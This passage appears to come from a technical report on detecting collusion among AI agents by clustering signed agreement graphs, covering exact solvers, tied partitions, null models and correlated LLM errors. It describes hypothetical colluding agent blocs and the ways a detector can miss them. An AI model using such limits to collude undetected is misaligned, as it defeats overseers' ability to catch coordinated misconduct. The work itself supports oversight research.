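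The difference between the bounds, usually expressed as a percentage, is the optimality gap. A solver can stop early, either at a time limit or when the gap falls below a tolerance the user has chosen. In most of their comparisons, Aref and Ng set a time limit of ten minutes and a tolerance of 5%. The total of a partition from such a run is guaranteed to be close to the best total, but the partition is proven to be the best only if the gap is zero.

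### Sizes that solvers can handle

An earlier exact method, Brusco and Steinley's K-balance partitioning, builds partitions one agent at a time, putting each agent in an existing group or a new one. It searches the resulting tree of choices by branch and bound. Arınık and colleagues report that Figueiredo and Moura found it performed poorly with more than 20 agents. Aref and Neal put the limit of earlier exact methods for any number of groups at about 40 agents.

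Two groups made faster progress. Aref (2019), in *Signed Network Structural Analysis and Applications with a Focus on Balance Theory*, notes that older exact algorithms could not process graphs with even a few hundred edges. Aref's linear programs handled graphs with 15,000 edges in under a minute on inexpensive hardware, and graphs with up to 100,000 edges in at most 9.3 hours on a high-performance computer. Aref and Neal (2020), in *Detecting coalitions by optimally partitioning signed networks of political collaboration*, then partitioned collaboration networks in the US Congress by closing the gap between bounds.

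Their 2021 programs extended this to more groups. The largest graph had 448 legislators and 31,936 edges. On a server with 32 processors, the membership program with k = 7 took 1.66 hours and the pair program took 5.28 hours. When Aref and Neal repeated the runs on a laptop with a newer version of the solver, the times fell to 23.58 and 10.28 minutes. The pair program was now faster, although it had about 120 times as many constraints.

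Aref and Neal warn that other graphs with 30,000 edges may take longer, and benchmark results support this. Aref and Ng report results for 26 graphs with between 30 and 797 nodes, whose weights are agreements minus disagreements. An earlier study classed 21 of these as easy, meaning that the relaxed program gave a true partition without splitting into cases, but that study's collection also includes much harder graphs with 50 or 60 nodes. Aref and Ng consider their method reliable on ordinary hardware for graphs with up to 5,000 edges, or about 100 agents if every pair has an edge.

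The difficulty of finding the best partition depends on the number of frustrated edges as well as the number of agents, so even a large committee is easy to divide if few edges are frustrated. Kellerhals and colleagues describe a simple method for graphs in which every pair has a sign. It finds a triangle with exactly one negative edge, flips the sign of one of the triangle's edges, and repeats until no such triangle is left. At least one edge in each such triangle has to be frustrated, so if the best partition has q frustrated edges, trying all three choices each time finds it within 3^q sequences of flips. For the committee of seven, that is nine sequences. More refined methods reduce the 3 to 1.62.

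Solving is also faster when the graph has clear groups. Sukegawa tested graphs of 30 nodes on a laptop. The reduced program took between 6 and 26 seconds when the signs were chosen by coin toss, and between 0.2 and 1.1 seconds when there were five equal groups and each sign had a 75% chance of matching them.

The rule for marking edges can determine whether a graph is easy or hard to solve. For their 2021 programming contest, Kellerhals and colleagues turned tables of similarity scores into graphs by joining every pair whose score exceeded a threshold, and they tried nine thresholds on each table. A standard solver finished some of the resulting graphs within a minute but had not finished others after three hours. The final 200 contest graphs included 45 that the solver had not finished, but the organisers had chosen the graphs to cover a range of difficulty, so this is not a typical failure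 rate.

With ten agents, an overseer has no reason to accept a partition that hasn't been proved optimal, and with thirty the proof is still likely to take only seconds. With several hundred, the proof may take minutes or never finish, so the overseer should check the optimality gap before treating the solver's partition as the best one.

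## Near-optimal and tied partitions

An overseer usually wants to know about particular agents, such as whether B belongs in the same group as A. A single partition can give a misleading answer for two reasons. With thousands of agents, the overseer may have to accept a partition that is not the best one. Even with a few agents, several partitions may be equally good but put B in different groups.

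### The pivot algorithm

For 10,000 agents, the pair program would need up to 500 billion triangle constraints. The pivot algorithm is far cheaper. Cao, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Static to Dynamic Correlation Clustering*, credit it to Ailon, Charikar and Newman. It works on graphs in which every pair has a sign:

1. Pick an agent at random from those not yet in a group. This agent is the pivot.
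2. Form a group from the pivot and every remaining agent that has a positive edge to it.
3. Set that group aside and repeat until no agents remain.

The result depends on the order of the pivots. In the committee of seven from the previous section, the best partition was {A, B, C, D} and {E, F, G}, with two frustrated edges. If C is the first pivot, the algorithm finds this partition. If D is first, E joins D's group, and the result is {A, B, C, D, E} and {F, G}, with six frustrated edges. The average over all orders is about 3.6 frustrated edges.

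On any complete graph, the average number of edges the pivot algorithm frustrates is at most three times the minimum. Suppose forming a pivot's group frustrates the edge between two other agents. Either both joined the pivot although they disagree with each other, or only one joined although they agree. In both cases the three agents form a triangle with exactly one negative edge. Each of the three was equally likely to be the pivot, and each choice would have frustrated a different edge of the triangle. The best partition must also frustrate at least one of these edges. So, on average, at least a third of the edges the algorithm frustrates are also frustrated in the best partition, which gives the factor of three. According to *Correlation Clustering Beyond the Pivot Algorithm*, no better analysis could lower this factor.

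A single run can still do worse than that. Suppose V agrees with ten other agents, which all disagree with one another. The minimum is nine frustrated edges. The algorithm picks V as the first pivot one time in eleven, and it then puts all eleven agents in one group, with 45 frustrated edges. An overseer can guard against this by running the algorithm many times and keeping the partition with the fewest frustrated edges.

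### What an approximation factor promises

An algorithm has an approximation factor of c if its partition never has more than c times the minimum number of frustrated edges. For an algorithm that makes random choices, this bound may hold only on average. *Approximate Dual Separation for the Cluster LP* (García-Soriano and Schohn, 2026) gives the best factor now known for complete unweighted graphs, 1.387. According to *Constrained Correlation Clustering* (Azizeddin, Kipouridis and Varma, 2026), the first algorithm with a fixed factor, from 2004, had a factor above 15,000. Later algorithms reduced it to 4, 3, 2.5, 2.06, 1.994, 1.73 and 1.485. Under a standard assumption about hard problems, no fast algorithm can have a factor below 24/23, or about 1.04.

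Graphs with missing pairs or arbitrary weights are much harder. The best known factor for them grows with the logarithm of the number of agents, so the guarantee for 10,000 agents is about twice as loose as for 100. A large improvement is unlikely, because guaranteeing any fixed factor is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture is true (Cao and Xu, 2026, *Optimal Approximation for Constrained Correlation Clustering via Repulsion*). The conjecture is about puzzles made of many constraints. It says that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles where nearly all the constraints can be met together from those where almost none can. OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the conjecture in October 2026 (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

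Some incomplete or weighted graphs are easier than this worst case. *Correlation Clustering with Random Partial Information* (2026) shows that if pairs are missing at random, at a fixed rate, the factor need only grow with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of agents. García-Soriano and Schohn's factor of 1.387 also holds for weighted graphs in which, for every pair, the penalties for separating and grouping the two agents add up to 1. For example, a pair that agreed on 70% of its votes would incur a penalty of 0.7 if separated and 0.3 if grouped, so every partition incurs at least 0.3 for that pair. These unavoidable penalties raise the minimum total, so the guarantee of staying within 1.387 times that minimum is weaker.

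An algorithm with a high approximation factor for maximising satisfied edges can still return a partition with much more than the minimum frustration. *Hermite Brings a Laptop* (2026) gives an algorithm for arbitrary weights that satisfies at least 78% as much weight as the best partition. If the best partition satisfies 95% of the total weight, the algorithm is guaranteed to satisfy only 74%. That could leave 26% unsatisfied, about five times the minimum frustration of 5%.

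None of these approximation factors limits the number of agents placed in the wrong group. Suppose 100 agents form two camps of 50, and every agent agrees with its whole camp and with 21 of the 50 agents in the other. The best partition separates the camps and frustrates 50 × 21 = 1,050 edges. Putting all 100 agents in one group frustrates 50 × 29 = 1,450 edges, which is 1.38 times as many. An algorithm with a factor of 1.387 could return this single group and still be within its guarantee, even though it groups every agent with all 50 agents from the other camp.

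### Three agents, three best partitions

Finding a partition with the minimum number of frustrated edges does not necessarily identify the colluding agents either, because several partitions can tie for the minimum, as happened in the foundation's committee under the stricter marking rule. The smallest example has three agents, where A agrees with B and B agrees with C, but A disagrees with C. There are five ways to divide them.

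| Partition | Frustrated edges | Number |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | A–C | 1 |
| {A, B}, {C} | B–C | 1 |
| {A}, {B, C} | A–B | 1 |
| {A}, {B}, {C} | A–B, B–C | 2 |
| {A, C}, {B} | all three | 3 |

Three partitions tie for best, so the signs do not determine who belongs with B, but a solver normally returns only one of them. An overseer who saw {A, B} and {C} might investigate A and B and clear C, although the evidence for investigating B and C is equally strong.

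Ties involving larger groups can change the overall conclusion. Arinik, Figueiredo and Labatut (2021), in *Multiplicity and Diversity*, describe two sets of nodes with only positive edges inside each set and equal numbers of positive and negative edges between them. Whether the sets are kept apart or merged, 18 edges are frustrated. If the nodes were agents, one best partition would show two opposing camps and the other a single united group. They also found a graph of only seven nodes with 22 best partitions.

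### How often ties occur

To measure how common ties are, Arinik, Figueiredo and Labatut generated 22,200 complete signed graphs with 16 to 36 nodes. For each graph, they first divided the nodes into two, three or four groups of about equal size and gave every edge a sign that matched this planted partition. They then swapped the signs of randomly chosen positive and negative edges until a set share of all edges contradicted the planted partition, and listed every best partition of the resulting graph.

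The best partition was unique in 45% of the graphs with two planted groups, 28% of those with three and 21% of those with four. These percentages include graphs in which most of the signs were wrong, so they are not estimates for real voting records. The number of ties depended heavily on the share of wrong signs. These are the results for two planted groups, with 100 graphs behind each average:

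| Share of wrong signs | Best partitions, 16 nodes: average (most) | Best partitions, 36 nodes: average (most) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) |
| 20% | 1.33 (5) | 1.00 (1) |
| 30% | 4.63 (36) | 2.25 (11) |
| 50% | 5.87 (45) | 9.82 (159) |
| 80% | 20.01 (361) | 14.82 (127) |

Having more nodes made no clear difference overall. An overseer whose best partition leaves few frustrated edges is less likely to face a tie, but can't rule one out. Among graphs with 16 nodes and three planted groups, those whose best partition frustrated 10% to 15% of the edges had 4.25 best partitions on average and 55 at most.

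Tied partitions are often similar. Arinik and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of optimal partitions of a graph and grouped similar ones into classes. Of the graphs with ties, 66% to 74% had only one class, depending on the number of planted groups. But a class can contain very different partitions if a series of small changes connects them, so they also looked for a core, the largest set of nodes whose placement relative to one another never changes. In some graphs with a single class, the core was almost empty.

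Even a small difference can matter if it concerns the agent under suspicion. The same study made a graph of 11 parties from a magazine's chart of friends and enemies in the Syrian war in 2015. Six partitions tied, with seven frustrated edges each. Islamic State was alone in all six, and the Syrian government was always with Russia, Iran and Iraq, but the Kurds were with the government in some and against it in others.

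Missing edges can create many more ties, because an agent with few positive edges can often move between groups without making the partition worse. In their later work on enumeration, Arınık and colleagues found 22 best partitions for a network of 99 US senators in which about half of the pairs had an edge. Four networks of relations between countries, in which about a fifth of the pairs had an edge, each had between 34 and 201 best partitions. Three biological networks, in which at most 1.5% of the pairs had an edge, each had at least 50,000, the point at which the researchers stopped counting.

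### Listing every best partition

When a committee is too large for checking every partition, the overseer can find all the ties by running the pair program repeatedly. The first run gives the minimum. The overseer then adds a constraint that the total may not exceed this minimum, and another that excludes the partition already found. Since y_ij is 1 when agents i and j are together, the overseer can exclude a partition P by requiring that

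sum of (1 − y_ij) over pairs together in P + sum of y_ij over pairs apart in P ≥ 1.

The left-hand side counts the pairs on which a new partition differs from P, so the constraint requires at least one pair to change. If the first run on the three-agent example returns {A, B} and {C}, the constraint is (1 − y_AB) + y_AC + y_BC ≥ 1. The second and third runs return the other two best partitions, which the overseer also excludes. The fourth run finds no solution, which proves the list is complete.

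Restarting the solver from scratch every time is slow. OneTree keeps the solver's tree of cases from the first run and searches it further for ties. Arınık and colleagues' own method, EnumCC, takes each best partition it finds and checks whether moving up to three agents gives another best partition. It runs the solver again only when these moves find no new ones. EnumCC was faster on most of their randomly generated graphs, but OneTree did better on many sparse ones.

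Listing all the best partitions remains much harder than finding one. On 21 of 60 complete graphs with 50 nodes and 40% to 60% wrong signs, neither method finished within 12 hours.

### Statements about a pair of agents

With a complete list of the best partitions, the overseer can report, for each pair of agents, the share of those partitions that put the pair together. Arinik and colleagues record these shares in a table they call a consensus matrix. In the three-agent example, A and B are together in two of the three best partitions, B and C in two, and A and C in one. Reporting these shares is more honest than reporting {A, B} as a group, because they show that B is grouped with C as often as with A.

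The share of best partitions that group two agents together is not the probability that they belong together, let alone that they are colluding. V and the ten agents it agrees with have 55 best partitions, in which V has either one partner or two. Each of the ten is grouped with V in only 10 of the 55, or 18%, because V has many possible partners. The shares would be just as low if V were secretly working with all ten.

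Shares also leave out partitions that are only slightly worse than the best. The committee of seven has a unique best partition, so every share is either 0% or 100%. To test how strongly the signs support a pair's placement, the overseer can force the pair into the opposite arrangement and solve again. Forcing A and B apart raises the minimum number of frustrated edges from two to three, while forcing D and E together raises it to six. The signs therefore support separating D from E much more strongly than grouping A with B.

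This test takes only one extra run for each pair, so it may be practical when a full list is not. If the minimum does not rise, the pair's placement is undetermined. But the test needs exact solutions, because the increases are small. Cao and Xu's approximation algorithm, which allows forced pairs, guarantees only that its result is within slightly more than twice the minimum. For the committee of seven, an error of that size could hide the difference between two frustrated edges and three.

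## Turning behaviour into positive and negative edges

A solver takes the edge signs as given, so if they are wrong, it finds the best partition of the wrong graph. The third premise, that a record of behaviour yields the right signs, depends on several choices by the overseer, each of which reasonable people could make differently.

### Which decisions count

The overseer could compare agents on every application, on those from one university, or on those that passed by a single vote. A narrow selection can expose a bloc that rarely acts. In the earlier committee where E, F and G decided five of 100 applications, every edge in the full record was positive. On those five applications alone, the "more than half" rule gives the groups {E, F, G}, {B, C, D} and {A}. This separates the bloc, but it also groups B, C and D, three honest agents that agreed only in voting no. The overseer would also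 need to suspect the university already to know to pick these five applications.

The same people can form different groups on different subjects. *Signed Graph Analysis for the Interpretation of Voting Behavior* partitions the French members of the European Parliament by their votes on agriculture in 2012–13 and on economics in 2009–10. The centre-left shared a group with the right on agriculture, and with the environmentalists and the radical left on economics.

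Divisive items can even lead clustering methods to find groups among voters who barely differ. In *Community detection in bipartite signed networks is highly dependent on parameter choice*, Candellone, van Kesteren and colleagues (2024) simulated voters whose opinions all lay near one central value and gave them items from two opposite extremes. When nearly everyone voted on everything, both of the main methods they tested split these voters into groups that the simulation did not contain, probably because small leanings to one side decided which items each voter supported.

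The overseer must also choose whether to compare the agents' answers from before or after they talk. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning via Signed Graph Modeling*, which introduces a system called SIGMA, describes three agents, none of them asked to collude, that first answered a multiple-choice question with B, G and B. The correct answer was G. After discussion under a rival system they answered B, B and B, and after discussion under SIGMA they answered G, G and B. The first agent therefore agreed with only the third before discussion, with both others after the rival system's discussion, and with only the second after SIGMA's.

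Early answers are better evidence of a prior arrangement than final votes, because honest persuasion has not yet brought the agents into agreement. But a bloc that forms during the discussion shows up only in the final votes. An overseer who can record both should keep the two records separate.

### Correcting agreement for chance

On yes-or-no questions, two agents agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the share of questions on which they agree is

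0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that two agents with 95% accuracy and independent errors would agree on 90.5% of binary questions. Raw agreement between accurate agents therefore mostly reflects their accuracy.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

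Kappa is 1 when two agents always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would if they answered independently, and negative when they agree less often than that. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used it to compare the errors of people and image classifiers, scoring each answer only as right or wrong. For the two agents here, observed and expected agreement are both 0.82, so kappa is 0.

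*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives an interpretation of kappa that suits collusion. If two equally accurate agents answer independently, except that one copies the other on some share of the questions, kappa equals that share. Copying 30% of the answers would give a kappa of 0.3, while raw agreement would rise only from 82% without copying to 87.4%.

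This works only if the overseer knows the right answers. Kappa more commonly compares the answers themselves, and then accuracy inflates it again. If half of the correct answers are yes, each of the same two agents answers yes half of the time. The expected agreement is then 0.5, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.64, even though the agents are independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, criticise the usual kappa for not adjusting for accuracy. The foundation's overseer can't avoid this problem by scoring votes as right or wrong, because nobody has a list of which applications deserved funding.

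When questions have several options, scoring answers only as right or wrong also counts two agents that choose different wrong answers as agreeing. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, counts them as disagreeing. It can also use the probability that a model gives to each option, so that two models leaning 51 to 49 in opposite directions do not count as complete opposites.

Even with an answer key, one kappa threshold does not suit every pair. An agent that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time can agree on at most 70% of questions. Their expected agreement is 58%, so their kappa cannot exceed 0.29, however closely they cooperate. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives a general upper limit of (1 − d)² / (1 + d²) for two agents whose accuracies differ by d. If only one of the agents is always right,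 kappa is 0.

### Null models and the signed backbone

Without an answer key, the overseer can estimate how much agreement to expect from each application's popularity and each agent's tendency to vote yes. Researchers who study legislatures developed this approach because raw counts of agreement link even opponents. *backbone* (2022), which describes software for this approach, gives the example of US senators Stabenow and Cruz, who sponsored some of the same bills despite being far apart politically.

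Neal, Domagalski and Sagan (2021) explain in *Comparing Alternatives to the Fixed Degree Sequence Model* that requiring a fixed number of shared bills favours the most active members and ignores how many sponsors each bill had. If two senators sponsor a bill with 88 others, that is weak evidence about their own relationship.

A signed backbone gives a sign only to pairs whose agreement differs significantly from what a null model predicts. Aref and Neal built their graphs of legislators this way:

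1. They counted the bills that each pair of legislators had sponsored together.
2. For each legislator and bill, they estimated the probability of sponsorship in a world where sponsorship was random, but each legislator still sponsored as many bills on average, and each bill still had as many sponsors on average.
3. From these probabilities they worked out how likely each possible number of shared bills was for each pair.
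4. They marked a pair plus if its real number was significantly above expectation and minus if it was significantly below, and otherwise drew no edge.

A stricter null model keeps every total exact by repeatedly shuffling the table of sponsors and bills. When shuffling takes too long, Neal and colleagues recommend the faster version that matches the totals only on average, which gives similar but slightly more cautious results. They also stress that no single backbone is the "true" one, since each null model gives its own.

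Failing to sponsor a bill is not the same as opposing it, so yes-or-no votes need a slightly different calculation. Gallo, Saracco and Squartini (2025), in *Statistically validated projection of bipartite signed networks*, set the probability that agent i votes yes on item a at

p_ia = 1 / (1 + e^(β_i + δ_a)).

They tune β_i and δ_a until the expected number of yes votes by each agent and on each item matches the actual number. Agents i and j then agree on item a with probability p_ia p_ja + (1 − p_ia)(1 − p_ja). If all items were equally popular, two lenient agents that each voted yes on 80% of them would agree on 68% by chance. A lenient agent and a strict one that voted yes on only 20% would agree on 32%.

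The popularity of each vote matters just as much. Suppose a large pool of outside agents has voted on the same 100 applications as the committee. 95% of the pool votes the same way on 60 of them, and the pool splits evenly on the other 40. Two independent agents that vote like members of the pool would agree on 60 × 0.905 + 40 × 0.5 = 74.3 applications on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.9.

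| Agreements out of 100 | "More than half" rule | Compared with the null model |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Plus | Plus |
| 75 | Plus | No edge |
| 60 | Plus | Minus |

The pair that agrees 60 times agrees more often than not, but it still gets a negative edge because independent agents would agree 60 times or fewer in less than one in a thousand records.

The outside pool is necessary because a small committee gives poor estimates of popularity. If five agents split three to two, the application's popularity is 60%, and the formula gives an expected agreement of 52%. But only four of the ten pairs, or 40%, can agree on such a vote, so ordinary pairs look opposed. A bloc's own votes also distort the estimate by making whatever it supports look more popular. When measuring a pair's shared wrong answers, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman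 and Markou, 2026) uses only the other models in its study to estimate how often wrong answers coincide.

### Many pairs, many tests

A committee of 448 legislators has 100,128 pairs. If the overseer tested each at the 1% level, about 1,000 pairs would receive an edge even if everyone acted independently. Aref and Neal used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false edge in the whole graph to 1%. It ranks the pairs by p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme under the null model. With m pairs, the smallest p-value must be below 0.01/m, the next below 0.01/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. In their largest graph, 31,936 pairs, or about a third, received an edge.

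Estimating such small p-values by shuffling takes a lot of computation. For 100,128 pairs the first cut-off is one in ten million, so the overseer would need at least ten million shuffled tables to estimate a p-value that small. Gallo and colleagues use a less strict correction, which limits the expected share of false edges among those drawn. It allows more edges, but some of them are probably false.

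Either correction makes it hard to establish edges from short records. The foundation's committee of six has 15 pairs, so at the 5% level the smallest p-value has to be below 0.33%. Two members deciding by coin toss would agree on all eight applications 0.39% of the time, so even perfect agreement would not produce an edge under Holm–Bonferroni.

In very long records, by contrast, even a slight excess of agreement can be statistically significant. Over 10,000 applications with the same mix as before, expected agreement is 7,430 with a standard deviation of about 39. A pair that agreed 7,600 times would receive a plus for agreeing on 76% of applications, when independent agents would agree on 74.3%. Chance is an unlikely explanation for that excess, but the relationship may still be weak. Weighting each edge by the size of the excess would keep such slight ties from counting as much as strong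 ones.

### Pairs with little shared record

Geirhos and colleagues require all decision makers to face the same items, but agents in a real organisation may join late, abstain or review different applications. For each pair of members, *Signed Graph Analysis for the Interpretation of Voting Behavior* scores a vote as +1 if they agree, −1 if they disagree and 0 if either abstains. It leaves out votes that either missed and averages the rest, so a handful of votes can produce as strong an edge as hundreds. Philippe de Villiers, a French member, missed 27 of 35 votes on economics and ended up in a group by himself. The study attributes his many strong negative edges to these absences and considers the edges not very meaningful.

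Counting absences as behaviour can greatly change the number of groups found. Gallo and colleagues analysed votes from the first ten US Congresses in two ways. The first used only bills that both members had voted on. The second also counted a bill as agreement if both had missed it and as disagreement if only one had. With a null model that kept only the overall numbers of yes, no and, where relevant, missing votes, minimising frustrated edges gave two groups in the House of Representatives under the first approach and 32 under the second.

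It is safer for an overseer to leave a pair unmarked when the two agents share few votes. A test against a null model does this automatically, since a few votes cannot produce a significant result, but the missing edges allow more tied partitions.

### SIGMA: signs from a language model's judgement

SIGMA is the closest existing use of correlation clustering on language-model agents, though its purpose is to find a better answer, not to detect collusion. Its nodes are the agents' independent responses to a single question. If all the agents agree, the system returns their answer at once. Otherwise a language model labels every pair of responses as support, contradiction or uncertain, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The model compares reasoning as well as final answers, so two responses with the same answer do not automatically support each other. Any label with a confidence below 0.5 becomes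 uncertain.

SIGMA then solves the weighted form of correlation clustering, with supporting pairs as positive edges, contradicting pairs as negative edges and the confidence of each label as its weight. Uncertain pairs add no penalty, whether they are grouped together or apart. The program checks every partition of up to eight responses. When partitions tie, it chooses one with more groups, so that responses are not grouped merely because no evidence separates them. SIGMA then picks one response to represent each group, two representatives question each other, and a final model weighs the evidence without treating a larger group as more likely to be right.

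Before forming the groups, SIGMA looks for unbalanced triangles to help choose which labels to reassess. This check uses two-group balance, so it counts three responses that all contradict one another as unbalanced. The partition, however, allows any number of groups and would put each of the three in its own group. This inconsistency had no effect in the main tests, which used at most three responses and reassessed one pair. Three responses form only one triangle, so the check raises the priority of all three pairs equally or of none.

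The main tests also hardly needed correlation clustering. SIGMA changes "support" to "uncertain" when two responses give different valid answers, and it skips the graph when all the answers match. Three valid answers that don't all match therefore have at most one supporting pair, and grouping that pair while leaving the third response on its own never violates an edge.

Across six tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, SIGMA averaged 89.37%, compared with 88.53% for the best rival and 83.95% for a single model answering directly. Removing components, such as the contradiction labels, generally lowered accuracy, but none of these experiments replaced the partition itself. Accuracy was lower with four responses than with three.

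An overseer could borrow the "uncertain" label, which keeps weak evidence from becoming an edge. But detecting collusion would require adding up signs over many questions. Labels based on reasoning could also miss a bloc whose members give different reasons for the same vote.

### Moving the threshold

The threshold between plus and minus can change how many groups the clustering finds. Candellone and colleagues clustered 11,628 users of Menéame, a Spanish news site, by their votes on stories. Their method has a setting for how much users must agree before grouping them improves the score. At a low setting, it found one main group of 10,629 users and another of 978. When they doubled the setting, it found three main groups, of 6,166, 2,902 and 2,323 users.

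The same thing can happen with five agents. Suppose they vote on 100 applications and agree this often:

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 84 | 74 | 70 |
| B | | 82 | 72 | 72 |
| C | | | 78 | 76 |
| D | | | | 86 |

The overseer marks a pair plus if it reaches the threshold and minus if it does not.

| Threshold | Best partition | Frustrated edges |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | {A, B, C, D, E} | 0 |
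| 75 | {A, B, C}, {D, E} or {A, B}, {C, D, E} | 2 |
| 80 | {A, B, C}, {D, E} | 0 |
| 83 | {A, B, C}, {D, E} or {A, B}, {C}, {D, E} or {A, C}, {B}, {D, E} | 1 |
| 85 | {A, B}, {C}, {D, E} | 0 |
| 88 | {A, B}, {C}, {D}, {E} | 0 |
| 91 | Every agent alone | 0 |

Five of the seven thresholds give a perfect fit, each with a different partition, so the overseer can't use the number of frustrated edges to tell which threshold is right.

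A null model replaces the threshold with a significance test, but it doesn't determine a unique grouping here either. If the expected agreement is again 74.3, with a standard deviation of 3.9, only A–B and D–E differ significantly from it after a Holm–Bonferroni correction for ten pairs at the 5% level. These two pairs get positive edges and no pair gets a negative one, so five partitions fit perfectly. SIGMA's tie rule would give {A, B}, {C} and {D, E}, while Aref and Neal's search for the optimal partition with the fewest groups would put all five agents together.

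## Agreement that is not collusion

The fourth premise can fail even when every sign is right and the best partition is unique, because agents that never cooperated may still agree far more often than chance. They may make the same mistakes, favour agents that carry the same label, or settle into camps as they interact. An overseer can control for each cause, but no single control covers all three.

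### Shared errors

Two accurate agents agree often because both are right, so their wrong answers are a better guide to what else they have in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The answers came from two public leaderboards, Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, and HuggingFace's, with 349 models and 12,032 questions.

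| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong option, average over pairs | 60% | 42% |
| Rate if models chose among wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |

Models from the same company matched more often, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. On HuggingFace, a shared architecture added another 8 points. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where the match rate was over 13 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Choosing strong models from different companies therefore does not make a committee's members independent. Records of how models are related can also be incomplete. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. That pair would get a positive edge at almost any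 threshold.

Grant review has no answer key. The most similar task in this study had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Kim and colleagues measured the difference between each model's ratings and a human's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences correlated at about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, since one odd human rating makes both models look wrong in the same direction.

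The random rates in the table assume that every wrong option is equally attractive. If a question has one plausible wrong answer, independent models will tend to pick it, and the overlap needs no further explanation. Ding (2026) addressed part of this problem in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, which compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same option 50% to 71% of the time. Ding then shuffled the wrong answers, keeping only each model's general preference for certain answer letters, and the rate fell to between 27% and 38%. The difference was statistically significant for two of the three Claude models, but each comparison rested on only 12 to 15 questions. The shuffle also did not account for questions where one wrong option is especially attractive.

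Tieman and Markou corrected for that pull with 38 models and ten sets of questions. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate h, the average probability that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If models i and j are wrong on shares p_i and p_j of the questions, then among the questions that at least one of them gets wrong, the expected share with the same wrong answer is

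h × p_i p_j / (p_i + p_j − p_i p_j).

With error rates of 20% and an h of 0.6, this comes to 6.7%. Tieman and Markou then looked at how far each pair exceeded its expected share. Pairs that wrote alike on unrelated, open-ended prompts, as measured using file compression, tended to exceed it by more. After they allowed for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the correlation between difference in writing and excess shared errors averaged −0.22 and was negative on all ten sets. The relationship is modest, but it means that tempting options do not account for all the variation between pairs. Difficult questions may account for some of it, because multiplying p_i by p_j assumes that the two models err independently.

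Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also tried to remove the effect of difficulty. They studied models judging which of two responses was better, so there was only one wrong answer and no wrong option could be more tempting than another. Among six leading models, the average correlation of errors was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between three versions of Google's Gemini. Adjusting for the difficulty of each item barely changed the average over all pairs of leading models on one dataset (0.465 before, 0.467 after) and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. But they measured difficulty by the errors of weaker models, which on the first dataset had a correlation of only 0.07 with the errors of the leading models. Such a weak adjustment could hardly have changed the average much, so items that confuse only strong models may still explain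 the overlap.

Shared errors also reduce what a large majority is worth as evidence. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, a common approximation treats them as equivalent to

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 for a panel of nine, which makes them worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independence would predict fewer than one. An overseer who assumed independence would find those 51 unanimous errors very suspicious.

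Some errors coincide for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models the same 500 multiple-choice questions four times, moving the options to new letters each time. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in the models' right and wrong answers followed the letter of the correct option, not the content of the question. The small model Llama-3.2-1B chose "A" in 81% of its replies to the original order. When Ali counted an answer as correct only if the model was right in all four orders, little structure remained, and most of that came from two pairs of nearly identical models and possibly Llama-3.2-1B. This does not contradict Kim and colleagues, because Ali recorded only whether each answer was right, not which wrong option a model chose.

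Ali also had single models answer the same questions many times. A model got groups of questions right or wrong together only when every question in a pass shared a random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. Two committee members given the same seed or examples could likewise agree without colluding.

### Groups that follow a label

Agents may also treat one another differently because of what they know about each other. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of 9, 12 and 25 agents, drawn from three, four and five model families. Some groups had equal numbers from each family, and others had one family in the majority.

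The agents played two games. In Leader Election, they voted for a leader until one candidate had at least 75% of the votes. In Exclusion, they repeatedly voted to remove a member until only a few were left, and each removal needed about two-thirds of the votes. Each round, every agent sent its vote and a short message to two others of its choice. The whole group succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained by favouring its own family.

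Del Giudice and colleagues varied what the agents knew about each other. Some groups saw no family labels, some saw the true ones, and some saw labels that the researchers had shuffled so that every agent carried a false one. They ran each version 50 times. From the record of each run they built an agreement graph, in which the edge from agent i to agent j had the weight

w(i → j) = (times j's next vote matched the vote i had sent it) / (times i sent j a vote and j was still playing in the next round).

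If i wrote to j in five rounds and j then voted the same way i had in four of them, the weight w(i → j) is 0.8. The edge is directed because it measures whether j follows i, so w(j → i) may differ.

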